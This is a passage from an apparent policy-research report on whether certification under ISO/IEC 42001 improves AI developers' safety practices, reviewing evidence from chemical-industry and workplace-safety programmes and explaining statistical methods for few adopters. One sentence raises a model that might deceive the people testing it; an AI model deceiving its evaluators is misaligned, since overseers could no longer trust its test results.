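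The outcome is hard to manipulate, because companies had to report any accident that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The size of the estimate is less convincing. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give accident rates of 1.59 per 100 plants a year among members and 1.12 among non-members. The large estimated benefit depends on the assumption that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate among non-members.

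The model's estimates are also inconsistent. The programme prevented an estimated 5.75 accidents per 100 plants in the category covering process failures and breaches of rules related to its codes. That is almost twice the estimated fall in all accidents, even though the category contains only 212 of the 304 accidents in the data. The other accidents were too rare for a rise in them to explain the difference, so at least one of the estimates must be far off. Both are significant only at the 10 per cent level.

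Matching gives a smaller and more plausible estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That implies a fall of about 29 per cent from the rate members would have had without the programme. This assumes that matched members and non-members did not differ in unrecorded ways that affected accidents. The result suggests that the programme may have made plants safer even though it did not visibly reduce pollution.

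Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to differences in costs and benefits. A company can prevent some accidents if its managers are more attentive, which saves money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and the company may gain nothing from that expense if the emissions are unregulated.

### What compulsory audits added

Critics of the early programme blamed its failures on the lack of outside checks. The trade association created a good test of that claim in 2002, when it announced that all members would need certification by independent auditors. Certification started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete it. Auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years. They could combine the audit with one for ISO 14001, an environmental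 management standard.

Members did not choose when this requirement began, which removes one kind of self-selection. A company that disliked audits could still leave the association, however. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

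An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), shows that the program appeared to reduce emissions when changes were measured in pounds, but not when they were measured in percentages. Without any adjustments, the gap in average emissions between members and non-members narrowed by about 58,000 pounds after 2005, a highly significant change. In percentage terms, the two groups' emissions fell at statistically indistinguishable rates. Members had started with much higher emissions, so the same percentage fall removed more pounds.

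Some of the draft's models show members improving relative to non-members in 2009 and 2010, so audits may take time to have an effect. But the 2008 recession was also changing how much each plant produced in those years. The draft includes only plants that reported emissions until the end of the period, so its findings may not apply to plants that closed.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities owned by 566 companies and found that the audits had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, about one for every 78 years of plant operation in the earlier data, so even a study of this size could miss a moderate improvement.

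These studies estimate the effect of adding audits to a programme that companies had already joined. According to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Auditors may have found little because members were by then doing what the law required anyway.

### The 33/50 programme and earlier trends

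In February 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The baseline was 1988, so reductions made before the programme began counted towards the targets. Prakash reports in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures* that about 1,300 of nearly 10,000 facilities agreed to take part.

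Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 46.9 per cent between 1990 and 1995, while releases of other chemicals in the same federal database fell by 25.3 per cent. Prakash takes this as a sign that the programme worked. But releases of the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 15.4 per cent between 1988 and 1990, or about 8 per cent a year. At that pace they would have fallen by another 34 per cent by 1995 without any programme.

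| Assumption about 1990 to 1995 without the programme | Expected fall | Implied effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 46.9 |
| Same fall as other chemicals | 25.3% | 21.6 |
| Continuation of the 1988 to 1990 pace | 34.2% | 12.7 |

These figures compare chemicals, not participants with non-participants, so they cannot show whether joining made a difference. Trends cause the same difficulty in studies of individual companies. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the programme had significantly reduced pollution, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the effect disappeared once they accounted for changes over time that affected all companies. If emissions were falling everywhere, leaving those changes out of the model would make part of the general decline look like an effect of the programme.

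### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

ISO 14001 is a closer comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, because both are certifiable ISO management system standards. In their review of research on ISO 14001, Vidovic and colleagues single out Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), two studies that compared adopters with non-adopters over time. Both studies found, using different methods, that certified facilities reduced emissions more than uncertified ones.

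Other studies of ISO 14001 are less encouraging. King and colleagues (2005) found that certification indicated continuing effort on a facility's management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Vidovic and colleagues advise caution about some of the most favourable early studies, which relied on surveys of managers who had probably chosen certification themselves and were then asked to judge its results. Their own finding on Responsible Care is also a reason not to assume that similar audits would repeat ISO 14001's apparent success, since the association had modelled its certification on that standard.

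ISO 9001, the quality standard, is far more common but less informative here. Lo and colleagues cite research by Corbett and colleagues (2005) linking certification to better operating performance. Higher profits are not a safety outcome, and a company can earn them by winning customers who insist on a certificate. Companies also often adopt quality, environmental and safety standards at about the same time, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which one changed their conduct.

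### What separates the favourable findings

The table sets the main results beside the conditions that might explain them.

| Study | Outside audit | Source of the outcome data | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, OHSAS 18001 | Yes | Employers' injury records, held by a federal agency | 20% fewer cases |
| Lo and colleagues, OHSAS 18001 | Yes | Government inspections | Fewer violations |
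| Ghahramani and Summala, OHSAS 18001 | Yes | Companies' injury records | No clear effect |
| King and Lenox, Responsible Care | No | Compulsory emission reports | Slower improvement or no clear effect |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Responsible Care | No | Compulsory emission reports | No reduction, some increases |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, Responsible Care | No | Compulsory accident reports | Fewer accidents |
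| Vidovic and colleagues, Responsible Care | Added in 2005 | Compulsory emission reports | No clear effect |
| Li and colleagues, Responsible Care | Added in 2005 | Accident records | No clear effect |

Outside audits do not explain the pattern. Accidents seem to have fallen under Responsible Care before it introduced outside audits, and neither accidents nor emissions improved detectably afterwards. The kind of audit may still matter. Prakash describes a ranking of audits from least to most credible: internal audits, audits by an industry association, audits by outsiders whom the company pays, and audits by outsiders whom it does not pay. OHSAS 18001, ISO 14001 and the later Responsible Care all used auditors paid by the company, so none of these studies tests the last kind. Experiments that randomly assign auditors would be a better guide to whether an auditor's independence matters.

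Sanctions are a more plausible explanation, but it has been poorly tested. Responsible Care never expelled anyone for poor performance. King and Lenox contrast it with the nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They cite another scholar's view that this body greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but practically every American nuclear operator belonged, so that view does not rest on a comparison with non-members. With OHSAS 18001, the pressure came from customers. Apple, Cisco and others asked suppliers to become certified, so a supplier that lost its certificate could lose orders.

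Independent outcome data make a finding more believable, but not necessarily more favourable. Factories had to report their emissions whether or not they had joined a programme, so researchers could detect that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than non-members. If researchers had only had the self-assessments that members sent to their trade association, their main finding would probably have been steady progress.

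The type of outcome measured may explain more of the pattern. Injuries and accidents cost a company money, and managers can prevent some of them cheaply, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. The favourable estimates for OHSAS 18001 and for accidents under Responsible Care fit this explanation, as do the poor results for pollution. The favourable studies of ISO 14001 do not fit it, and neither does the finding that later audits had no effect on accidents. The explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but there are too few programmes to confirm it.

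### Which conditions ISO/IEC 42001 shares

Under ISO/IEC 42001, companies pay outsiders to audit them, as under OHSAS 18001 and the later version of Responsible Care. The early version of Responsible Care relied on self-assessments, so it is a better guide to pledges such as the White House commitments.

The harm to a company from losing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on its customers. A small software vendor that needs the certificate to win contracts is in much the same position as a supplier to Apple. A frontier developer probably has less to lose, because its customers have few equivalent models to switch to. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe regulators in Japan and Europe who threaten stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes. Governments could strengthen the sanction for AI companies in a similar way.

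Of these conditions, an independent record of outcomes is clearly missing. No government has comparable figures on AI developers' safety failures going back before 2023. The incident reports required by California's SB 53 began only in 2026, so they may help to evaluate later standards but cannot provide a baseline for the first certificates.

### From factories to AI developers

The factory results could plausibly apply to AI. The standards probably worked by making managers look for hazards, name someone to deal with each one and check that the work was done, none of which is specific to factories. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that Responsible Care reduced accidents by directing senior managers' attention to safety, which senior managers at a software company can neglect just as easily. Some AI failures, such as a data leak or an agent damaging a customer's files, also harm the developer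 directly.

AI developers may have more to gain than manufacturers did. Lo and colleagues note that most American manufacturers had managed safety for decades before OHSAS 18001, so the standard usually improved or replaced an existing system. AI developers have had much less time to build such systems. Certified manufacturers that spent more on research relative to their assets also had larger safety gains, which Lo and colleagues attribute to the complexity of these companies' operations. Frontier AI developers are among the most research-intensive companies.

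The case against is stronger for the risks that matter most at frontier developers, because closer attention from managers helps less when nobody knows how to fix the problem. Factory hazards were mostly familiar, and safety managers knew how to deal with them, such as by putting a guard on a machine. But an AI developer can write a careful impact assessment, conclude that its model might deceive the people testing it, and still have no reliable way to prevent this.

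The rate of minor injuries is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Even the favourable accident study found no significant reduction in fatal accidents, though there were too few to draw a conclusion. Ghahramani and Summala cite a large explosion at an Esso plant that a safety management system did not prevent. Similarly, a developer might have fewer data leaks and faulty releases after certification while its chance of a catastrophic failure stayed the same.

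Frontier developers' incentives to improve safety may resemble companies' incentives to cut pollution more than their incentives to prevent workplace injuries. Delaying a profitable model for more safety tests is expensive, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Responsible Care did least to reduce harms that fall mainly on outsiders. An OHSAS 18001 certificate also usually covered the site where the injuries happened, whereas an AI developer's certification may not cover model training.

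The older studies make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 modestly reduces routine, countable failures in the products it covers, but they give little reason to expect it to change decisions about releasing dangerous models. A modest reduction would also be hard to detect. A study of six companies in Iran was too small to confirm or rule out a 20 per cent fall in injuries, and there are hardly more frontier developers to compare.

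## Statistical tests with one to five adopters

Even if the parallel trends assumption holds, an estimate can be far off by chance when only a few companies have adopted a standard. Practice scores move for many reasons unrelated to the standard, and these movements would largely average out across hundreds of adopters but not across one to five.

Researchers usually judge an estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as large as theirs if the null hypothesis, that the safety standard had no effect, is true. By convention they reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5 per cent or less, so a valid test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. None of the tests below corrects for self-selection.

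### Why ordinary standard errors fail

A difference-in-differences estimate varies by chance because both groups do:

variance of the estimate = (spread among adopters)² / number of adopters + (spread among comparison companies)² / number of comparison companies

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of companies' score changes within a group. Ordinary software estimates it from residuals, the differences between each company's change and its group's average. With only one adopter, the group's average equals that company's change, so the residual is zero. The software then sets the first term to zero, although that term accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

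Suppose one adopter and 100 comparison companies each have a true standard deviation of 10 points (invented figures). The true variance of the estimated effect is 100 + 1 = 101, so its standard error is about 10 points. The software counts the adopter's contribution to the variance as 0 instead of 100, so it reports a variance of 1 and a standard error of 1 point. Any estimate larger than about 2 points in either direction then looks statistically significant, and chance alone produces one that large about 85 per cent of the time.

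*Inference with few treated units*, a survey by Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025, last revised May 2026), simulates this situation with 100 comparison units and no true effect. The test was meant to wrongly find an effect 5 per cent of the time.

| Adopters | True variance divided by average estimated variance | Share of tests that reject a true null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 84% |
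| 2 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 15% |

These conditions were favourable because chance movements followed a normal distribution and were equally large in both groups, so the error rate with five adopters could be higher than 15 per cent in real data. Researchers often use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation between one company's scores in different rounds, but these fail in the same way. Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting them when there is only one adopter.

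The standard error is unreliable when the number of adopters is small, whatever their share of the sample. Five adopters among 105 companies are too few, while 500 among 10,500 would be enough, although the share is the same. Adding comparison companies therefore does not make the standard error reliable.

### Borrowing the spread from comparison companies

We cannot tell from one adopter's score change how much such changes usually vary. In *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* (2011), Conley and Taber proposed estimating this variation from the comparison companies.

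In an invented example, an adopter gains 14 points more than the average of nine comparison companies, whose changes differ from that average by −9, −6, −4, −2, 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9 points. None differs by as much as 14, so the adopter's gain looks unusual. In Conley and Taber's basic formula, the p-value is the share of comparison companies with a deviation at least as large as the estimate, which here is 0/9, or zero. That is far too strong a conclusion to draw from nine companies, because the formula was meant for large comparison groups.

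Alvarez and colleagues recommend a version that also works in small samples. Each of the ten companies takes a turn as the supposed adopter, and the researcher recalculates the estimate each time. The real adopter's estimate is the largest of the ten, so the p-value is 1/10. No result could have given a smaller one:

smallest p-value with one adopter = 1 / (comparison companies + 1)

With one adopter and nine comparison companies, a placebo test cannot produce a p-value of 5 per cent or lower, even if the adopter's score doubles. The lowest possible p-value is exactly 5 per cent with 19 comparison companies and below 5 per cent with 20. There are probably fewer than 20 uncertified frontier developers in the world.

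Correcting for the small number of adopters can change a study's conclusion. Conley and Taber estimated that HOPE, a scholarship programme in the American state of Georgia, raised college enrolment by 7.8 percentage points. With standard errors clustered by state, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.8 to 9.7 points. Their method, with 41 comparison areas, gave an interval from −1.0 to 20.7 points, which includes zero. When they studied all ten states that had introduced such scholarships, the interval was 1.2 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero.

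The method assumes that chance movements have the same distribution among adopters and comparison companies, whereas parallel trends requires only that they have the same average. If an adopter's score naturally varied 1.5 times as much as the others', a test meant to give false positives 5 per cent of the time would give them about 19 per cent of the time, assuming normal distributions and many comparison companies.

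Researchers also cannot use the comparison companies to estimate how much the effect varies among adopters. Certification might change one company's behaviour a lot and another's not at all, depending on who runs the process. Adopters' scores would then vary more than comparison companies' scores, and a confidence interval for the average effect could be too narrow. The test would still be valid for the narrower hypothesis that the standard had no effect on any adopter.

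### Companies of different sizes

Chance movements usually differ between large and small organisations. Ferman and Pinto (2015), in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, show that Conley and Taber's test rejects too often when the adopter is small and too rarely when it is large. Their remedy applies when each outcome is an average over M observations. The variance of a group's change is then:

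variance = A + B / M

A comes from events that affect the whole group, and B comes from differences between individual observations. The researcher estimates both from the residuals, then rescales each comparison group's residual as if that group were the adopter's size.

Suppose that outsiders run safety tests on developers' models and record the share each developer passes, with A = 4 and B = 3,200 (invented figures). A developer with 640 tests has a variance of 4 + 3,200/640 = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 percentage points. A developer with 100 tests has a variance of 4 + 3,200/100 = 36, so its standard deviation is 6 points. The researcher therefore doubles the first developer's residual before using it as a guide to the second's.

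In Ferman and Pinto's simulations, the method was reliable with about 25 groups, one of them treated. There are fewer comparable AI developers than that. The formula also does not suit a practice score that rates every company on the same 30 indicators, because M is then the same for all of them. The companies' spreads may still differ for another reason, such as how close each company is to the maximum score. A researcher could model that instead, but would need enough comparison companies to estimate the relationship.

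### Shared shocks and different adoption dates

Having more than one adopter reduces chance error, but by less if the adopters' scores tend to move together. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, so a new demand from cloud customers could raise both companies' scores without affecting most of their rivals. *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2026) shows that the methods of Conley and Taber and of Ferman and Pinto can still work with one adopter if most comparison companies are only weakly related to each other. With several adopters, the same methods can reject a true null hypothesis too often.

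If three adopters' chance movements have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 26 per cent larger than if they were independent. With many comparison companies and normal distributions, a test that ignores this correlation finds an effect when there is none about 12 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

Alvarez and Ferman offer several more conservative tests. One assumes the worst case, in which adopters' outcomes move together perfectly, so three similar adopters provide no more precision than one. Others give shorter confidence intervals but require assumptions about how closely companies are related, which would be hard to check for AI developers.

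The test needs a further adjustment when companies adopt at different dates. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) estimates each adopter's effect over its own dates and then averages the results. It calculates the comparison companies' residuals over the same dates to account for correlation between errors in overlapping periods. The method also produces confidence bands that cover the effects at all dates together, so a researcher who looks at 12 months of results is less likely to mistake a chance result in one month for an effect. It still needs many companies that never adopt, and there may not be enough of them once frontier developers are certified.

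### Tests based on past scores

A researcher can instead compare an adopter with its own past. Ferman and Pinto calculate the gap between the adopter and the comparison companies in every period, then check whether the gap after adoption is unusual compared with the gaps before it. This test works with a single comparison company and allows the adopter to be more volatile than others.

The test needs a long record of scores in which random variation followed the same pattern throughout. With one round of scores after adoption, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the total number of rounds, so reaching 5 per cent takes 19 earlier rounds. The Transparency Index has had three rounds and the AI Safety Index four. Even monthly scores would have had to begin by May 2022 to provide 19 rounds before ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. The White House commitments were made during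 that period and may have changed the pattern of variation.

### Sign-change tests

Sign-change tests use the variation among the adopters. If a standard has no effect and chance gains and losses are symmetric, an adopter is as likely to gain 8 points on the comparison group as to lose 8. Suppose three adopters gain 6, 8 and 10 points, an average of 8. The researcher switches the signs of these gains in every possible way, which gives eight combinations. Only two, all positive and all negative, have an average at least 8 points from zero, so the p-value is 2/8, or 25 per cent.

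This is the smallest p-value possible with three adopters, however large their gains. Significance at the 5 per cent level requires at least six adopters. AWS, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce are only five adopters, even if an evaluator ignores the differences between their certificates.

The test allows adopters to have different spreads and the effect to vary randomly between them. But it assumes symmetry, which is doubtful for practice scores because a company near the top of the scale can lose many more points than it can gain. The standard version also requires many comparison companies and the same expected effect at every adopter.

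Alvarez and colleagues compared several tests in simulations with 30 comparison units, under conditions where all of the tests were valid. Their version of Conley and Taber's test detected true effects most often, whether there were two, five, six or ten adopters. They advise researchers to choose the test whose assumptions are most believable in their case, or to report the p-values from all the reasonable tests and rely on the largest. In studies of AI developers, the largest p-value would often be too high to reject the null hypothesis.

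### What ten companies allow

With several adopters, a researcher can also recalculate the estimate for every possible group of supposed adopters. This permutation test can produce much smaller p-values because the number of groups grows quickly. For three adopters among ten companies it is:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

| Adopters among ten companies | Possible groups of adopters | Smallest p-value, permutation test | Smallest p-value, sign-change test |
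|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 45 | 2.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.8% | 6.3% |

(With five adopters, swapping the two groups reverses the sign of the estimate but not its size, so at least two of the 252 results tie for the largest.)

If the three adopters improved more than any of the other 119 possible groups of three companies, the p-value is 1/120. We could take that figure at face value if the adopters had been chosen by lottery, because every group would have been equally likely to adopt. But well-prepared companies were probably more likely to apply for certification.

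Suppose that three of the ten companies are well prepared and would have improved most even without the standard. If there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly these three adopt it, a permutation test will give a p-value of 1/120 at least half the time, even if the standard has no effect. Ferman and Pinto note that the test could allow for companies' unequal chances of adopting if researchers knew those chances, but a few adopters are not enough to estimate them.

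The test is also valid without a lottery if the changes all ten companies would have had without the standard are independent and have the same distribution. This is Conley and Taber's assumption again, and it is hardly more plausible here. A small developer that publishes its first safety report might gain 30 points in a single round, which a company near the top of the scale cannot do.

An evaluator could make the assumption more believable by permuting adopter status only among similar companies. If five of the ten companies are frontier developers and include all three adopters, there are ten possible groups of three, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.8 to 10 per cent. If the adopters are the only frontier developers, there is one possible group and the p-value is always 100 per cent.

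### The smallest effect a study could detect

Suppose an evaluator scores ten invented companies out of 100, once before and once after three of them adopt. Without the standard, their score changes would be independent and normally distributed, with a spread of 10 points in both groups. The standard error is then:

10 × √(1/3 + 1/7) ≈ 6.9 points

A common target is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect, which researchers call 80 per cent power. With a spread estimated from only ten companies and a 5 per cent test, the effect must be about 3.2 standard errors:

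3.2 × 6.9 ≈ 22 points

The smallest detectable effect is about 34 percentage points with one adopter and 20 with five. On a list of 20 practices, the effect with five adopters equals slightly more than four practices per adopter. These figures come from a t-test that pools the spread of adopters and non-adopters, and they are valid only if all of the test's assumptions hold.

A spread of 10 points may be too low, because the falls in the Transparency Index scores of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral between 2024 and 2025 had a spread of about 14 points. With that spread, the smallest detectable effect among ten companies would be 31 points, though four companies' score changes on a revised index are only a rough guide.

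In such a study, a result that is not statistically significant provides little evidence either way, and reporting it as "no effect" would be a mistake. If the standard raised adopters' scores by 10 points, the evaluator would miss the effect about three times in four. The evaluator would detect an effect of 5 points, or one practice in 20, only about 10 per cent of the time. If the estimate is 4 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −12 to 20, so the standard could have done considerable harm, had no effect, or done as much good as its supporters hope.

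Significant results also mislead, because they tend to exaggerate small effects. An estimate in this panel has to be about 16 points to pass the test, so if the true effect is 5 points, an estimate that passes will usually be at least three times the true effect. A published finding that certification greatly improved three developers might therefore reflect a small effect inflated by chance, even without self-selection.

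More comparison companies would help only a little. With three adopters and an unlimited number of comparison companies, the smallest detectable effect falls from 22 to 16 points, because chance movements in the adopters' outcomes remain. Conley and Taber found the same in simulations where the true effect equalled the standard deviation of the new shocks that hit each group in each period. With five adopters, their test detected the effect 52 per cent of the time among 50 groups and 55 per cent among 1,000. Adding adopters helped more. Among 100 groups, the test detected the effect 14 per cent of the time with one adopter, 30 per cent with two, 54 per cent with five and 83 per cent with ten.

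### Measuring the same companies more often

Since new frontier developers are rare, an evaluator might score the existing ones every month. This reduces errors that change from round to round, such as a scorer overlooking a document or a company publishing a report just after the deadline. It does not reduce the effect of lasting changes, such as a new chief executive who expands safety testing. If a company makes such a change around the time it adopts the standard, it affects every later score.

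Suppose that lasting changes account for 64 of the 100 units of variance in the invented panel, and temporary errors for the other 36. With k rounds before adoption and k after it, the variance of a company's change becomes:

64 + 36 / k

With 12 rounds on each side, this is 67. The spread falls from 10 to about 8.2 points, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 22 to 18.1. Even with unlimited rounds, the smallest detectable effect would fall only to about 17.7 points. The gain would be smaller if a scorer misread the same policy every month, because that error would not average out.

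Frequent scores also make it easier to commit the serious error of treating repeated scores for the same company as independent. Ten companies scored 24 times produce 240 scores, but not 240 independent observations. In Conley and Taber's simulations with five adopters, a conventional test that treated each period's errors as independent rejected a true null hypothesis 14 per cent of the time when shocks partly persisted and 30 per cent of the time when they were permanent.

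Monthly scores would be more useful than annual scores for showing when conduct changed. For example, they could reveal that an adopter's score rose during audit preparation and then stayed level, which annual scores might miss. An evaluator could then ask the company what it did in the months when its score rose.

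## Synthetic control when few companies are comparable

Difference-in-differences usually gives every comparison company the same weight, regardless of how similar it is to the adopter. Synthetic control instead weights the other companies so that their average matches the adopter's earlier scores as closely as possible, and uses that weighted average as the counterfactual. Economists developed the method for cases with a single adopter, such as one state that passes a law, so it seems well suited to a standard that few AI developers have adopted. But it requires a weighted average of rivals that resembles the adopter, and for a leading developer there often isn't one.

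### Finding the weights

The researcher starts by choosing donors, the companies that could form part of the mixture. They must not have adopted the standard or changed their conduct because of it. A computer then looks for weights, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that bring the mixture as close as possible to the adopter before adoption. If the researcher matches only earlier scores, the weights w₁ to w_J on the J donors minimise the sum over all earlier rounds of:

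(adopter's score − w₁ × donor 1's score − … − w_J × donor J's score)²

The researcher can also match on other predictors, such as company size, and decide how much each one counts. The weights stay fixed after adoption, and the estimated effect in each round is the adopter's score minus the weighted average of the donors' scores.

In this invented example, one donor improves slowly and the other quickly.

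| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| Donor B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Adopter | 55 | 63 | 71 | 84 |
| Synthetic control (25% A, 75% B) | 55 | 63 | 71 | 79 |

The synthetic control matches the adopter in all three earlier rounds, and the estimated effect is 84 − 79 = 5 points. Difference-in-differences from round 3, with equal weights on the donors, gives 13 − 6 = 7 points, which overstates the effect because the adopter was already improving faster than the average donor.

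Synthetic control can therefore correct for some self-selection that breaks parallel trends. Suppose that a company's score without the standard is:

score = change shared by all companies + λ × μ + noise

Here μ is a hidden trait, such as how seriously managers take safety, and λ is how much that trait matters at a given time. Difference-in-differences removes the trait's influence only if λ stays constant. If a synthetic control has the same μ as the adopter, a rise in λ would raise both their outcomes by the same amount. Nobody can observe μ, but a synthetic control that follows the adopter closely through many rounds probably has a similar μ.

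With few rounds of data, a close match may be luck. The method can overfit by combining donors whose random ups and downs happen to resemble the adopter's, and this is more likely when there are more donors to choose from.

### California's tobacco programme

The standard illustration is California's Proposition 99, which voters passed in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated its effect from annual cigarette sales between 1970 and 2000. The first 19 years of data came from before the programme took effect in January 1989.

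They removed four states that had started large tobacco-control programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 donors. They matched on cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988, and on cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. Only five states received any weight: Utah (33.4 per cent), Nevada (23.4), Montana (19.9), Colorado (16.4) and Connecticut (6.9).

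In 1988 cigarette sales were 90.1 packets per person in California and 91.6 in the synthetic California. The donor states averaged 114.2. Between 1989 and 2000, California's annual sales averaged almost 20 packets per person fewer than the synthetic control's, a reduction of about 25 per cent. By 2000 the gap was about 26 packets.

To see whether chance could explain this, Abadie and colleagues ran a placebo test. They treated each of the 38 donors in turn as if it had passed the law and built a synthetic control for it. For every state, including California, they then divided the mean squared gap after 1988 by the mean squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of the 39. If every state had been equally likely to pass the law, the probability of California ranking first by chance would have been 1/39, or 2.6 per cent.

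Synthetic control cannot match some states at all, so the study of California's tobacco programme compared states by the ratio of their mean squared gap after the programme began to their gap before it. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person of any donor state in every year before the programme, so no average of other states could reproduce its record. Its mean squared gap before 1989 was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Likewise, no average of other AI developers could reproduce the record of one that leads them all on safety practices.

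### Conditions for using the method

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes the conditions under which the method gives reliable estimates. Most of these conditions apply to any comparison of a few cases, and AI developers meet few of them comfortably.

| Condition | AI developers |
|---|---|
| The effect is large compared with the outcome's usual movements | Doubtful: index scores have moved a lot for unrelated reasons |
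| Donors adopted nothing similar and had no large shocks of their own | Few candidates, and fewer each year |
| Nobody reacted before the start date | False for certification, because of audit preparation |
| The adopter did not affect the donors | Doubtful among close rivals |
| A mixture of donors can match the adopter | Often false for the leaders |
| There is a long earlier record | One or two published rounds |
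| There is enough later data for slow effects to appear | Possible, but donors may adopt in the meantime |

Abadie's remedy for early reactions is to backdate the start of the treatment. Backdating does not in itself bias the estimate, because synthetic control estimates a separate gap for each period, and the gap should be near zero in periods before any reaction. For ISO/IEC 42001, an evaluator could set the start at the standard's publication in December 2023 and see whether a gap opened during audit preparation or after certification. However, backdating leaves fewer earlier periods for constructing the synthetic control.

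Backdating also helps check the match. Abadie illustrates this with a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. With the start moved back to 1980, the synthetic West Germany still followed the real one through the 1980s, and the gap opened at about the time of reunification.

The German study also shows that two of the conditions can conflict. Austria made up 42 per cent of the synthetic West Germany, but reunification may have drawn trade and investment away from Austria, which would make the estimated loss to West Germany too small. Anthropic's most similar rivals, OpenAI and Google, are likewise the companies most likely to have copied its practices or felt pressure from the same customers.

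### An adopter above every donor

Suppose an adopter scores 70, 75 and 80 out of 100 in three rounds before certification, and 86 after it. The highest-scoring donor scores 60, 62, 64 and 66 in the same rounds. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest value, so the closest synthetic control is that donor alone.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 70 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
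| Best donor | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Gap | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |

The estimated effect depends on what the gap would have been without the standard.

| Assumption about the gap | Gap without the standard | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 0 | 20 |
| Its earlier average | 13 | 7 |
| Continued growth of 3 points a round | 19 | 1 |

The estimate of 20 is clearly wrong, because most of that gap existed before certification. Choosing between 7 and 1 is harder, and three earlier rounds are too few to decide it. The gap had grown steadily, which favours 1, but a company at 80 has less room to improve than a company at 64, so its lead might have stopped growing. The maximum score also limits the effect the evaluator could find. Even if the adopter had reached 100, extending the trend would give an effect of only 15 points.

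*The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) describes two opposite errors in handling such trends. If the adopter's scores drift for reasons of its own, the researcher may match it to donors whose scores drifted the same way by coincidence. Removing trends before matching, however, may also remove movements that the companies share.

*Synthetic Control* (2026) treats adopters that no mixture of donors can match exactly as the main case in practice, and a small mismatch like California's may do little harm. The mismatch can be much larger for leading AI developers, because the practices that make certification easy for them also raise their scores. Each leader that adopts also leaves the donor pool, which lowers the highest score a synthetic control can reach. Anthropic's grade on the first AI Safety Index was already higher than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so no average of those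 two could have matched it. Matching on size, customers and home country as well makes it more likely that the adopter falls outside the donors' range on at least one characteristic.

An evaluator can match companies on changes in their scores instead of the levels. That helps only if companies at different levels would have changed in the same way, and it can make the data noisier, because each change contains the random errors of two rounds. When no mixture of comparison companies gives a credible match, Abadie advises against using the ordinary method.

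### Why a longer record may not help

Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, show that bias from an imperfect match can persist however many earlier rounds the researcher has. This is because the method chooses the weights that minimise the earlier gaps. Those gaps shrink when the synthetic control shares the adopter's hidden traits, but also when the weights are spread over more donors so that their random errors cancel out. The chosen weights are a compromise between matching the traits and cancelling the errors.

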